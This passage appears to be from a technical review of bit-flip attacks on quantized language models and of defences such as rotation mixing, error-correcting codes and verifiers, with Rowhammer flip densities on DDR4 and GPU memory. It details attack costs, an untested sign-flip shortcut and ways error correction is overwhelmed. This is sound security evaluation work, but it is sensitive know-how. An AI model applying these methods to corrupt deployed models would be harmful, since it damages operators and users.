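Adding 2 to a code changes about two bits on average, if codes are evenly distributed. The lowest bit stays the same and the next one always changes. The bit after that changes half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on, which adds up to almost 2. Attacking 4,095 weights should then require flipping about 8,100 bits, but RoR's actual figure is 12,197, or 2.98 per weight.

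The "2 steps" are counted using the undefended model's step size. Rotation mixes the weights as well as the activations, so it can also shrink the largest weight, which sets the step size. If rotation reduces the largest weight for an output from 0.635 to 0.423, the step size falls from 0.005 to 0.00333. The attack still has to change each weight by 0.64/64 = 0.01, which is now 3 steps.

Adding 3 always changes the lowest bit. The second bit changes half the time and the third three quarters of the time. For each higher bit, the probability halves again:

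1 + 1/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + 3/16 + 3/32 + 3/64 + 3/128 = 2.98

For 4,095 weights, this predicts 12,189 bits, only 8 fewer than Liu and Chen counted. Real codes cluster around zero instead of being evenly distributed, but for a bell-shaped distribution the clustering raises the average by only a few hundredths of a bit.

The same calculation works for the other results. In this table, the fourth column gives a whole number of new steps that matches the observed count, and the last column gives the average number of bits that would change if that number were added.

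| Model and rotation | Change in original steps | Observed bits per touched weight | Change in new steps that fits | Predicted bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, Hadamard | 4.6 | 3.54 | 7 | 3.45 |
| OPT-125M, RoR | 5.7 | 3.72 | 9 | 3.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hadamard | 2.1 | 3.44 | 5 | 3.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoR | 2.8 | 2.99 | 6 | 2.95 |
| Llama-2-7B, Hadamard | 2.0 | 2.99 | 3 | 2.98 |
| Llama-2-7B, RoR | 2.0 | 2.98 | 3 | 2.98 |

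These fits require the original step to be about 1.5 times the rotated step on OPT-125M and Llama-2-7B, and a little over twice the rotated step on Qwen2.5-7B. These ratios are plausible, and they are similar for the two rotations of each model. The fits are not proof, however, because other whole numbers fit some rows equally well. For example, adding 3 would explain RoR's result on Qwen2.5-7B as well as adding 6 does. An evaluator with both models can compute the actual ratio from the two stored steps.

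The number of changed bits is a poor guide to the size of the change. Adding 4 to a code changes about 2 bits on average, fewer than adding 3, while adding 5 changes about 3.5. On the same 4,095 weights, a slightly different quantization step could move the reconstruction cost from about 8,100 to about 14,200 bits without changing how widely the defence spreads the fault. This is a good reason to report the number of touched weights alongside the number of changed bits. Part of the Hadamard rotation's twofold advantage over RoR on Qwen2.5-7B comes from this effect, since the rotation touches only 1.75 times as many weights.

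### The cost depends on the chosen failure

All three source faults lie on channels that RoR mixes to the full depth. Their sensitivities are 1.4, 3.9 and 6.0 times the threshold for full mixing. The reconstruction costs for these faults are therefore the highest that RoR can impose in those layers, apart from the small variations in bits per weight.

Reconstructing a critical bit on a less sensitive channel would require changing fewer weights. For a channel that RoR mixes to a depth of 5, the attacker would have to change 32 weights, which contain only 256 bits. At a depth of 1, the attacker would have to change two weights, or at most 16 bits. With a full Hadamard rotation, the attacker would have to change the same number of weights for every channel.

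Nobody has shown that single points of failure exist on such channels. But OPT-125M has roughly 180 critical bits, judging by the random trials, and Liu and Chen reconstructed only one of them. An evaluator should reconstruct several and report both the lowest and the typical reconstruction cost. Random injection followed by halving is a better source of test cases than a search of the most sensitive channels, because that search would select the faults RoR handles best.

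### What changed between the paper's versions

The first version of *Rotated Robustness*, from March 2026, reported higher costs and drew a much stronger conclusion from them. It tested two of the three models:

| Model | Bits in the first version | Bits in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17,877 | 12,197 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,494 | 6,133 |

Part of the difference arises because Liu and Chen originally compared the weights before and after the attack as floating-point numbers, whereas the revision compares the 8-bit codes that the deployed model stores. A small change to a floating-point number can flip several of its many low-order bits, which barely affect its value, while the 8-bit codes have no such bits for an attacker to flip.

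The defence also changed. It originally used a series of reflections, each spreading one outlier channel over the whole width of the layer. The revised design mixes channels in pairs and splits some layers into segments.

On Llama-2-7B, both designs spread the critical channel over 4,096 coordinates, so the new design shouldn't have affected the number of weights involved. The whole reduction in cost comes from the average number of bits per weight, which fell from about 4.4 to 3.0. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from about 4.9 to 3.0, and the number of weights fell from 3,584 to 2,048. The lowest cost in the revision, 1,906 bits, is for OPT-125M, which wasn't in the original reconstruction test.

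The counts for the other defences barely changed between the first version and the revision. RADAR's count stayed at two bits. FaR's fell from seven, which included the original connection and six linked ones, to six for the same models.

The conclusion changed more between versions than the numbers did. In the first version, Liu and Chen called the column-wide change the "optimal" way around the defence and said that no attacker could physically make so many precise flips. The derivation shows that this change is the only way to reproduce the old error exactly on every input. That doesn't make it optimal, because an attacker who wants to break the model doesn't need to reproduce that error.

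The revision drops the claim of impossibility and says that the procedure gives no global lower bound on the cost of an attack. In terms of the earlier definition, where n is the smallest number of bits with which the attacker can cause the failure,

n ≤ reconstruction cost

A successful replay proves that the attack works with the number of bits it changed, so the true minimum can't be higher. For RoR on Llama-2-7B, changing 12,197 bits is enough to break the model, but an attacker might need fewer.

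## Testing whether a cheaper attack exists

Every successful attack puts an upper bound on n, the smallest number of flips that breaks the model. If 79 flips are enough, n is at most 79. A lower bound is a much stronger claim, because proving it means ruling out every set of flips smaller than the bound. A search that fails to break the model doesn't prove a lower bound, because it rules out only the sets it tried.

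Brute force quickly becomes impractical as the number of flips grows. Flipping each of the 679 million weight bits in OPT-125M separately would settle whether n is at least 2. Settling whether n is at least 3 would also require testing about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take more than 7,000 years at a million tests per second. There are about 6 × 10⁸¹ possible sets of ten flips.

The number of weights an attacker must corrupt to reproduce the old failure is also an upper bound on the number needed to break the defended model. The bound is probably loose, because a real attacker doesn't have to reproduce that failure. An evaluator can run a fresh search on the defended model to find out how loose it is.

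### What the fresh searches found

Liu and Chen ran Progressive Bit Search separately on every defended version of eight models. The search used gradients to add one bit flip at a time to the rotated and rounded weights that the defended model stores, and it stopped after 100 flips. The table shows how many flips pushed perplexity above 100 under the two rotations.

| Model | Hadamard rotation | RoR |
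|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Mistral (about 12 billion parameters) | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | more than 100 | more than 100 |

The other defences did worse. Undefended models broke after 2 to 18 flips. FaR raised that count on six of the eight models, but all eight still broke within 46 flips. With RADAR, all eight broke within 100. Perplexity under RADAR sometimes fell when the search flipped another bit, probably because the new flip triggered the checksum and the software then erased a group of weights that earlier flips had damaged.

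On OPT-125M with RoR, 79 flips were enough to cause failure, while the reconstruction had used 1,906. With the Hadamard rotation, 40 flips were enough, compared with 2,714 for the reconstruction. The reconstruction counts therefore overstated the number of flips needed by a factor of at least about 24 for RoR and 68 for the Hadamard rotation.

The two measures also rank the defences differently. The Hadamard rotation spreads the critical channel more widely, so an attacker must corrupt more weights to reconstruct it, but a fresh search breaks the model with fewer. Because that search can use any weight in any layer, an evaluator can learn little from the spread of one channel about where the defended model is weakest. Liu and Chen report both a reconstruction count and a successful search against the rotations only for OPT-125M, so it isn't clear how often the rankings disagree.

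One weakness of the comparison is that the 79-flip attack does much less damage than the reconstructed fault. It only just crosses the failure threshold, and perplexity was still 139 after 100 flips, compared with 2,870 for the reconstructed fault. Matching that damage might take many more than 100 flips.

The true minimum for crossing the threshold is probably well below 79 flips. In three undefended models, the same search needed at least two flips when one was enough. The attacker in these tests also had only gray-box knowledge. A white-box attacker, who also knows the rotation, might find a smaller set of flips with the same search. Das and colleagues' AttentionBreaker, which found far more critical bits than Progressive Bit Search in undefended Llama-2-7B, is an obvious second search to try.

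The results depend partly on the 100-flip limit, since RoR would have survived on all eight models if the searches had stopped at 75 flips. The perplexities show which surviving models were close to failing. SmolLM2-360M with RoR went from 11.1 to 33.0 over the last 25 flips, so it might have failed soon afterwards. Llama-2-7B was at 5.31 after 100 flips, barely above its undefended clean score of 5.18.

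### How the amount of mixing changes the result

RoR's lower threshold is a fixed percentage of its upper one, and a smaller percentage means deeper mixing for the channels between the two thresholds. Liu and Chen repeated the search at three percentages. The table gives perplexity after 100 flips.

| Model | 15% (most mixing) | 30% | 45% (least mixing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 139 | 5,070 | 4,990 |
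| SmolLM2-360M | 33.0 | 3.38 million | 28.9 million |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.34 | 5.31 | 5.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.71 | 6.84 | 9.14 |

The setting makes a large difference in the two small models. At 30 percent, OPT-125M broke between 50 and 75 flips. At 45 percent, SmolLM2-360M broke within 30 flips, sooner than with the Hadamard rotation.

The reconstruction cost would hardly reflect these differences. The critical channel in OPT-125M lies above the upper threshold, so it gets the full depth at all three settings, and an attacker would have to change the same 512 weights each time. Yet perplexity after 75 flips was 94 at the first setting and about 4,500 at the other two.

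Liu and Chen used these results to choose 15 percent for models with fewer than a billion parameters and 30 percent for larger ones. The main comparison reused OPT-125M and SmolLM2-360M with the same type of attack, which favours RoR on those two models. Qwen2.5-0.5B gives a fairer comparison among the small models because it was not used to choose the percentages. On that model, RoR lasted 99 flips and the Hadamard rotation lasted 80.

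More mixing doesn't always make a model harder to break. The Hadamard rotation mixes every channel fully, but all three small models broke sooner with it than with RoR at 15 percent. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better at 30 percent than at 15. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each rotation includes a random list of signs and Liu and Chen give only one result per configuration. Repeating the search with several lists would show how much the counts vary.

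### Accuracy after 100 flips

Perplexity on Wikipedia text could stay low while the model gets worse at other tasks. To check for this, Liu and Chen applied the 100 flips found on each version of Qwen2.5-7B and tested the damaged models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Two of the sets were HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge.

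| Test | Questions | Hadamard rotation | RoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four subjects | 400 | 71.25% | 71.5% |
| HellaSwag | 100 | 73% | 72% |
| PIQA | 100 | 85% | 84% |

Both rotated models stayed close to their pre-attack accuracy, while the undefended model's accuracy fell sharply. The two rotated models' scores differ by one question on each test, far less than the standard errors of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points.

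Liu and Chen chose these flips for their effect on text prediction and did not search again for flips that would lower accuracy. These flips did little harm to the three tasks, but 100 flips chosen to lower MMLU scores might do more. An evaluator concerned about a specific task should therefore run the search on that task.

### Sixty-four large changes instead of 4,096 small ones

A white-box attacker may need to corrupt far fewer weights than exact reconstruction requires. The following argument is an original, untested calculation, not a published result.

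In the earlier four-channel example, reproducing the original flip took six bit changes in four weights, whose stored codes were 40, 0, 80 and 80. Flipping the sign bit of any one of these weights shifts the output by −2.56. Flipping two sign bits shifts it by −5.12, the same as the original flip, so the attacker needs two bit changes instead of six.

The saving grows with the width of the layer. Suppose the rotation spreads an activation x evenly over N coordinates, so that each holds x/√N. Exact reconstruction changes all N weights by δ/√N, where δ is the original change of 128 steps. If the attacker instead changes m weights by the full δ, each in the right direction, the output shifts by

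m × (x/√N) × δ

This equals the original error xδ when m = √N. For the critical channel in Llama-2-7B, N is 4,096 and √N is 64. Exact reconstruction moves 4,096 weights by 2 steps each, while sign flips move 64 weights by 128 steps each. Both total 8,192 steps, but each sign flip produces 128 of them by changing a single bit.

Rotation seems to make the quantization steps smaller, so a sign flip changes a weight by less in the rotated model than in the unrotated one. The last column of the table uses estimates of how much smaller the steps are, based on the bits per weight in the reconstruction results.

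| Model and rotation | Coordinates | Bits to reconstruct | Sign flips, equal steps | Sign flips, smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, RoR | 512 | 1,906 | 23 | about 36 |
| OPT-125M, Hadamard | 768 | 2,714 | 28 | about 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoR | 2,048 | 6,133 | 46 | about 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hadamard | 3,584 | 12,341 | 60 | about 140 |
| Llama-2-7B, RoR | 4,096 | 12,197 | 64 | about 96 |
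| Llama-2-7B, Hadamard | 4,096 | 12,264 | 64 | about 96 |

A sign flip can also move a given weight in only one direction, and the attacker needs some weights to fall and others to rise. About half the weights should allow the required change. In Llama-2-7B that leaves roughly 2,000 candidates, far more than the attack needs.

The effect on the other channels is the least predictable complication. Exact reconstruction affects only the critical channel because the small changes cancel for all the others, but a few large changes don't cancel. In the four-channel example, when the input is 1 in the second channel and 0 in the others, the original flip doesn't change the output, but flipping the sign bits of the first and third rotated weights shifts it by −0.64. In a real layer, thousands of channels would add such errors, which might damage the model further or partly offset the intended error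 on some tokens.

The published searches don't settle whether the argument is correct. Neither rotated 7B model broke within 100 flips, but the estimates for those models are close to 100 flips or higher. Progressive Bit Search is also poorly suited to finding this attack, because it keeps whichever flip does the most immediate damage, and most flips in this attack would do little until dozens had accumulated in the same column. For OPT-125M with the Hadamard rotation, the estimate of 42 flips is close to the 40 that the search needed, but this is probably a coincidence because the search could flip weights anywhere in the model.

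Testing the idea would take little compute. An evaluator who knows the rotation can work out the required direction for every weight in the column, list the weights whose sign bit allows a change in that direction, and flip those bits in batches of ten while measuring perplexity. If the model fails, the new upper bound on the number of weights an attacker must corrupt is in the tens or low hundreds instead of the thousands.

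### Pricing an attack by equal damage

Another way to measure a defence is to compare how many bit flips it takes to cause the same damage with and without the defence, whichever weights the attacker chooses. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) do this in *SANAI* for a defence that repairs flipped bits instead of diluting their effect.

In its language-model version, SANAI protects the top four bits of every weight in the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. Twelve weights form a codeword with 48 protected bits, from which the software computes 88 parity bits. When it reads the weights, it uses the parity bits to correct up to 12 errors per codeword. The parity bits need no extra memory because they replace the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, called carriers. A secret key hides the parity bits and can scatter neighbouring weights across different codewords.

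Each codeword covers 12 weights, and the code can correct up to 12 errors in it. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attacker who flips only sign bits can't cause more errors than the code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 16,056 sign bits in Qwen2-0.5B, and the repaired model had a perplexity of 17.65, the same as before the attack. To defeat the code, an attacker must put at least 13 errors into one codeword, which requires flipping two or more bits in the same weight.

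They tested an attack that does this by placing 13 errors in each codeword it targets. The table shows the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B after the software repaired what it could.

| Errors | Layout public | Layout scattered, key unknown | Layout scattered, key known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
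| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without SANAI, 26 flips chosen by AttentionBreaker raised perplexity to 11,935. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the public layout needs about 600 errors to do the same damage, or 23 times as many. The 600-error estimate lies between two measured points, 260 and 650 errors.

The ratio depends on the level of damage. The undefended model passes a perplexity of 100 between 3 and 10 flips, and the defended one between 130 and 260 errors. At that threshold, the defence could multiply the attacker's work by 13 to 65.

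Scattering the weights works very well against an attacker without the key, because no codeword then receives more than three errors, but it is not a dependable protection once the key leaks. Rahaman and colleagues argue that scattering also makes each error less damaging when the attacker holds the key, which their results support only in part. On Qwen2-0.5B, the key-holding attacker did less damage than the public-layout attacker at 260 and 650 errors, but more than three times as much at 1,300. On Llama-3.2-1B, the key-holding attacker did more damage at every number of errors they compared. With 1,300 errors, perplexity reached 48.7 under the key-holding attacker and 23.0 under the public-layout attacker.

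The figure of 600 is still an upper bound, and the code's limits suggest a lower one. The 26 original flips lie in at most 26 codewords. An attacker who knows the layout could add 12 errors to each, all in the lowest protected bit, where a flip moves the weight by only 16 steps. The software could then no longer restore those codewords, and the attack would need at most 26 × 13 = 338 errors. This calculation is also untested, and a failed repair might change further bits, which could help or hinder the attacker.

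All the counts in the table assume that the attacker cannot alter the carriers, which are the layers that the code does not protect. This rules out changes to both the parity bits and the unprotected weights. The assumption matters because flips in unprotected weights can bypass the defence. When SANAI covered only 20 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ten flips in a layer just outside the protected set raised perplexity to 64,978, exactly as they did without a defence. At 30 percent coverage, the protected set included that layer and the software undid all ten flips.

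Rahaman and colleagues let errors reach the carriers in a test on ResNet-18, an image classifier. With 12 percent of bits flipped at random, accuracy was 89.3 percent, compared with about 93 percent when the carriers stayed clean and 10.8 percent without protection. The code tolerates random damage to its parity bits fairly well, but an attacker who targeted those bits could reduce accuracy further.

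The 600 errors for SANAI and the 79 flips for RoR don't show which defence is stronger, because they come from different models, levels of damage and writable domains.

### Proving that no small attack works

A lower bound needs a proof that covers every possible attack up to a given size. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, 2025) built BFAVerifier, a tool that produces such proofs for small networks. They used it on classifiers for handwritten digits and on networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions.

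The tool starts from a set of inputs, such as one image and all slight variations of it, and the answer the network should give. For each weight, it works out the range of values an attacker could reach by flipping up to a chosen number of bits, at most four in the tests. It then calculates limits on how far the network's outputs could move over that range. If the correct answer always keeps the highest score within those limits, the weight is safe. The limits are cautious, so some safe weights fail this check. The tool passes the weights that fail to an exact solver, which either proves them safe or finds a working attack.

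On digit classifiers with about 8,000 to 52,000 parameters, the tool settled all 2,160 cases. In 120 of these, the weights were eight-bit, the input was a single unaltered image, and the attacker could flip one bit. The tool proved the network safe in 51 of those 120 cases and found a flip that changed the answer in the other 69.

Each of the 51 proofs establishes that n is at least 2 for one image. The tool can also allow several flips in the same weight, but Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change only one weight at a time. Allowing more weights makes the number of combinations explode. With K weights of Q bits each, an attacker who changes m weights and flips one bit in each has

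(K choose m) × Qᵐ

possible attacks.

On somewhat larger networks, the tool did not settle every case within the one-hour time limit. It settled 326 of 360 cases on networks with about 110,000 parameters and 306 on those with about 130,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the first stage on networks with up to 6.1 million parameters, but there they checked at most 200 randomly chosen parameters per layer.

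OPT-125M has about 85 million weights in its linear layers, roughly 650 times as many as the 130,000-parameter network. Language models also use smooth functions throughout, while the exact solver handles networks built from piecewise-linear functions. For smooth functions, Zhang and colleagues relied on the cautious first stage alone. Finally, an evaluator would need a proof about average perplexity over a long text, rather than about the answer to one input.

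Faster software may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies an attacker who can move every parameter anywhere within a range of real numbers. Proving safety against this attacker is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary set of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers, which researchers generally believe is harder than NP-complete problems. This is because a changed weight multiplies an activation that other changed weights have already altered, which produces products of unknowns. Such products don't occur when only the input varies, because the weights are known constants.

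Wurm's result doesn't apply directly to eight-bit codes, which can take only 256 values. With a fixed test text, an evaluator can check any proposed set of flips by running the model once. Both hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular model could be easier. But no verifier can yet handle a network close to the size of a language model. For the rotated Llama-2-7B, which a guided search failed to break with 100 flips, the proven lower bound on n is one flip.

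## What a bit count means on real memory

The counts so far assume that every bit the attacker chooses will flip. On real memory most of them won't, because each module has a sparse, fixed set of cells that can flip. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 30 server memory modules in *ECC.fail* and found that the positions of these cells differ between modules and that an attacker cannot control them. A bit count therefore measures only part of an attack's difficulty, which also depends on whether the required bits lie on cells that can flip.

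### How many cells can flip

Researchers usually express the density of flippable bits as the number per million bits. For 40 modules of DDR4, a common type of computer memory, Abumandour and colleagues cite densities from 0.11 to 2,065 in the rows tested, with a median of 33.

At the median density, about 22,400 of OPT-125M's 679 million weight bits would lie on flippable cells, so any particular bit has a 1 in 30,000 chance of being flippable. If the model has about 180 critical bits and is placed in memory at random, the chance that at least one of them can flip is about 0.6 percent. On the most vulnerable of the 40 modules, that chance is about 31 percent.

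A measured density also depends on the test. Most of these tests use Rowhammer, a way of disturbing memory cells from software. All 30 of Kamadan and colleagues' memory modules had bit flips on a dedicated test rig, but only 24 did on a server with error correction switched off. One pair of modules averaged 1,295 flips per row on the rig and 21 on the server, while another pair averaged 228 on the rig and 0.01 on the server.

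Outside the laboratory, most computers show no bit flips in automated tests. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) reports flips in 12.5 percent of 1,006 datasets, which were collected from 822 systems with a tool of the same name. Heckel and colleagues expect better tools to find more vulnerable systems, so a system that showed no flips is not necessarily safe.

Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) report in *Phoenix* that DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4, resists these attacks better, but they still caused flips in it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the researchers tested 15 modules, all from SK Hynix, so the result may not hold for other brands. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that tripling the refresh rate (how often the memory renews its contents) stopped the flips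 on their test systems.

### One exact bit or any bit

Computers usually hand out memory in pages of 4 KiB, or 32,768 bits. An attacker who needs one exact bit has to find a page with a flippable cell at the same position. If each cell is flippable with probability p, the chance that at least one of m pages qualifies is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Abumandour and colleagues assume that the attacker has searched 1 GiB, or 262,144 pages. At a density of 0.01 per million, the chance is 0.26 percent. This is a deliberately hard case, since even the least vulnerable of the 40 DDR4 modules had eleven times that density. At the median density of 33 per million, the chance is more than 99.9 percent by the same formula.

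CoarseHammer accepts a flip at any bit of the small high-precision tensors it targets. If the pages holding those tensors contain t target bits on average, the chance of landing at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × t)

For the six image models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, this gives 0.948 to 1.000 at the same density of 0.01 per million. The lowest value corresponds to about 1,100 target bits per page. Hitting any one of 1,100 bits is much easier than hitting one specific bit, even though the memory is equally vulnerable in both cases.

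One flip seldom breaks a model, so a high chance of causing one doesn't mean the attack works. Abumandour and colleagues therefore also ran CoarseHammer on a real desktop computer. Using 16 vulnerable pages, it flipped an average of 64 to 67 bits in the high-precision tensors of each of the four language models, enough to reduce their median accuracy to chance.

### The 12,197-bit reconstruction

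Reconstructing the old failure in Llama-2-7B under RoR takes 12,197 bit flips in 4,095 weights, all for one output. PyTorch, which Liu and Chen use, stores each output's weights side by side. At one byte each, the output's 4,096 weights fill exactly one memory page, or parts of two if the first weight falls partway through a page.

The attacker would have to flip 37 percent of the bits on that page, each at an exact position. A page holds about one flippable cell at the median density and about 68 at the highest density in the DDR4 tests. Even the densest modules on Kamadan and colleagues' test rig had about 650 per 4 KiB.

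Other software might store the weights of each input channel side by side instead. In this layer, two weights of the same output would then lie 4,096 bytes apart, so each would be on a different page. The attacker would need 4,095 suitable pages, each with about three flippable cells at exact positions. At the median density, the chance that a given page has three such cells is

(33 ÷ 1,000,000)³ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴

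An attacker would have to search more than 100 petabytes of memory to expect one match for a single weight, so the reconstruction is infeasible at this density with either layout. This supports Liu and Chen's original claim of physical impossibility for this attack, but not for attacks that need far fewer bit flips.

### A few dozen flips in different places

The fresh search that broke OPT-125M under RoR needed 79 flips and could place them in any layer. If the flips were spread at random over the model's 20,736 pages of weights, there would be about an 86 percent chance that no two shared a page. Each affected page would then need only one exact bit to flip, and a memory page that allows this is far easier to find than one that allows three.

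For r exact bits on different pages, Abumandour and colleagues divide the searched memory equally among the bits:

(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

This underestimates an attacker who can use any searched page for any of the bits, since a page that is useless for one bit may suit another. If all m pages are candidates for every bit, the chance is approximately

(1 − (1 − p)^m)^r

The table applies both formulas to 79 flips, again with 1 GiB searched.

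| Flippable bits per million | One exact bit | 79 exact bits, memory divided | 79 exact bits, every page usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0026 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.028 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 33 | 0.9998 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.986 |
| 2,065 | almost 1 | 0.92 | almost 1 |

At the median density, the attack ranges from impossible to nearly certain to succeed, depending on how freely the attacker can match pages to bits. A real attacker is probably somewhere in between. Each page would also contain about one other flippable cell, so the attack would cause dozens of unintended flips, though most would probably be harmless.

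Where the bits sit in memory can matter more than how many there are. The untested shortcut for Llama-2-7B under RoR, described earlier, needs about 96 sign flips in the weights of one output. PyTorch's layout would put them all on one page, where even the most vulnerable DDR4 module would have only about eight or nine flippable sign bits. If the software stored the weights by input channel, each flip would be on a different page and the shortcut would be much easier to carry out. An evaluator should therefore record how the running software arranges the weights in memory, which may differ from the model file.

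Rahaman and colleagues' SANAI also benefits from crowding, because an attacker has to put 13 errors into one codeword. If the codeword's 12 weights are adjacent in memory, the errors have to fall within 12 bytes, where even the most vulnerable DDR4 module would have only 0.1 flippable protected bits on average. Scattering the weights removes this physical obstacle for an attacker who has the key.

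An attacker can also start from the flippable cells and look for useful flips among them. Abumandour and colleagues simulated this approach on the six image models with DeepHammer, an older search method. At the two lowest densities, DeepHammer made more flips than CoarseHammer on every model. But at the lowest density it never reduced a model to chance accuracy, because too few of the flippable cells held bits that mattered.

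Evaluators can imitate this limit in software by marking 33 in every million weight bits at random, letting the search change only those bits, and repeating the test with new random selections. This restricted test would show how well a defended model resists attack on typical memory when the attacker can't control where the model is stored, so its result should not replace that of the unrestricted test.

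### Graphics memory

Large language models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. The first measurements of that memory found few flippable bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports 8 flips across four banks, or sections, of memory on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, which is about 0.002 flippable bits per million. It reports none on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that reassurance a year later by running both the old test and a stronger one on four banks of an A6000 with error correction off. The old test found 22 flips and the new one found 57,247. The table gives the new test's results on four cards.

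| Nvidia card | Flips per GB | Flippable bits per million |
|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 8.5 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 8.7 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 13 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 44 |

These densities are close to the DDR4 median, so attacks that need a few dozen flips can't generally be dismissed because a model is in graphics memory. The 12,197-bit reconstruction is still infeasible, because a 4 KiB stretch of the A5000's memory would hold between one and two flippable cells.

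Lin and colleagues found no flips on the cards they tested with GDDR6X, newer GDDR6 or high-bandwidth memory, which is common in data centres. That is encouraging, but the A6000 also looked almost immune until someone found a better test, so a measured density is only a lower bound on the density of cells that can flip.

Larger memory pages can make exact bits harder to reach on a graphics card. Nvidia cards can use 2 MB pages, and 1 GiB contains only 512 of them. At the A6000's density, the chance of finding one exact bit among those pages is about 0.7 percent, compared with 97 percent if the same 1 GiB is divided into 4 KiB pages. Searching all 48 GB of the card would raise the chance with 2 MB pages to only about 28 percent. Evaluators should therefore report the page size along with the density.

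### What hardware error correction changes

The A6000 can store extra bits that let it repair any single flip in a 16-byte block and detect any two. Three or more flips can cause a wrong repair that goes unreported. A few dozen isolated flips would therefore all be repaired. An attacker needs at least three flippable cells in the same block to corrupt a weight without being detected.

Such blocks are rare. Lin and colleagues found 57,247 flips in four banks of the A6000 with error correction off, but 94 detected errors and one silent corruption with it on. In the silent case, three flips led the hardware to change a fourth bit by mistake. Counting all four gives about 0.001 corrupted bits per million, compared with 13 without error correction. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single event.

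Lin and colleagues' other counts suggest that flippable cells are spread almost independently. If the cells were independent, the tested parts of the four cards should contain about 335 blocks with two flippable cells, and Lin and colleagues found 387. Under independence, the number of blocks with three flippable cells also grows with the cube of their density, so a card with twice the density would have about eight times as many.

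The protection is strongest against attacks that need exact bits, since each chosen weight would have to be in a block with three flippable cells. An attack that accepts any bit has more chances. But an attacker looking for silent errors would also cause many detected ones, and on these cards each detected error stops all running programs until someone resets the card. Lin and colleagues caused about one such stop per hour on the A6000. An evaluation based on perplexity or accuracy would not record these stops, because they make the model unavailable instead of making it give bad answers.

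Error correction in server memory has a similar weakness. Kamadan and colleagues found that two flips often trigger a wrong repair on the Intel servers they examined, and that four can go undetected. With error correction on, they produced lasting flips in about 2.5 hours without a crash.

Error correction on these graphics cards takes 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent, so some operators may leave it off. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell cards turn on correction inside the memory chips automatically if they support it. On earlier cards, users have to check the setting for system-level correction themselves. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its security contacts in August that error correction had stopped the earlier graphics-memory attacks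 but that GPUThor could overwhelm it.

Bit flips outside the model can make the bit count irrelevant. Lin and colleagues corrupted the tables that control access to memory and gained full control of the host computer, even with error correction on. An attacker with that control can overwrite the weights directly, no matter how many bit flips the defence would otherwise require.
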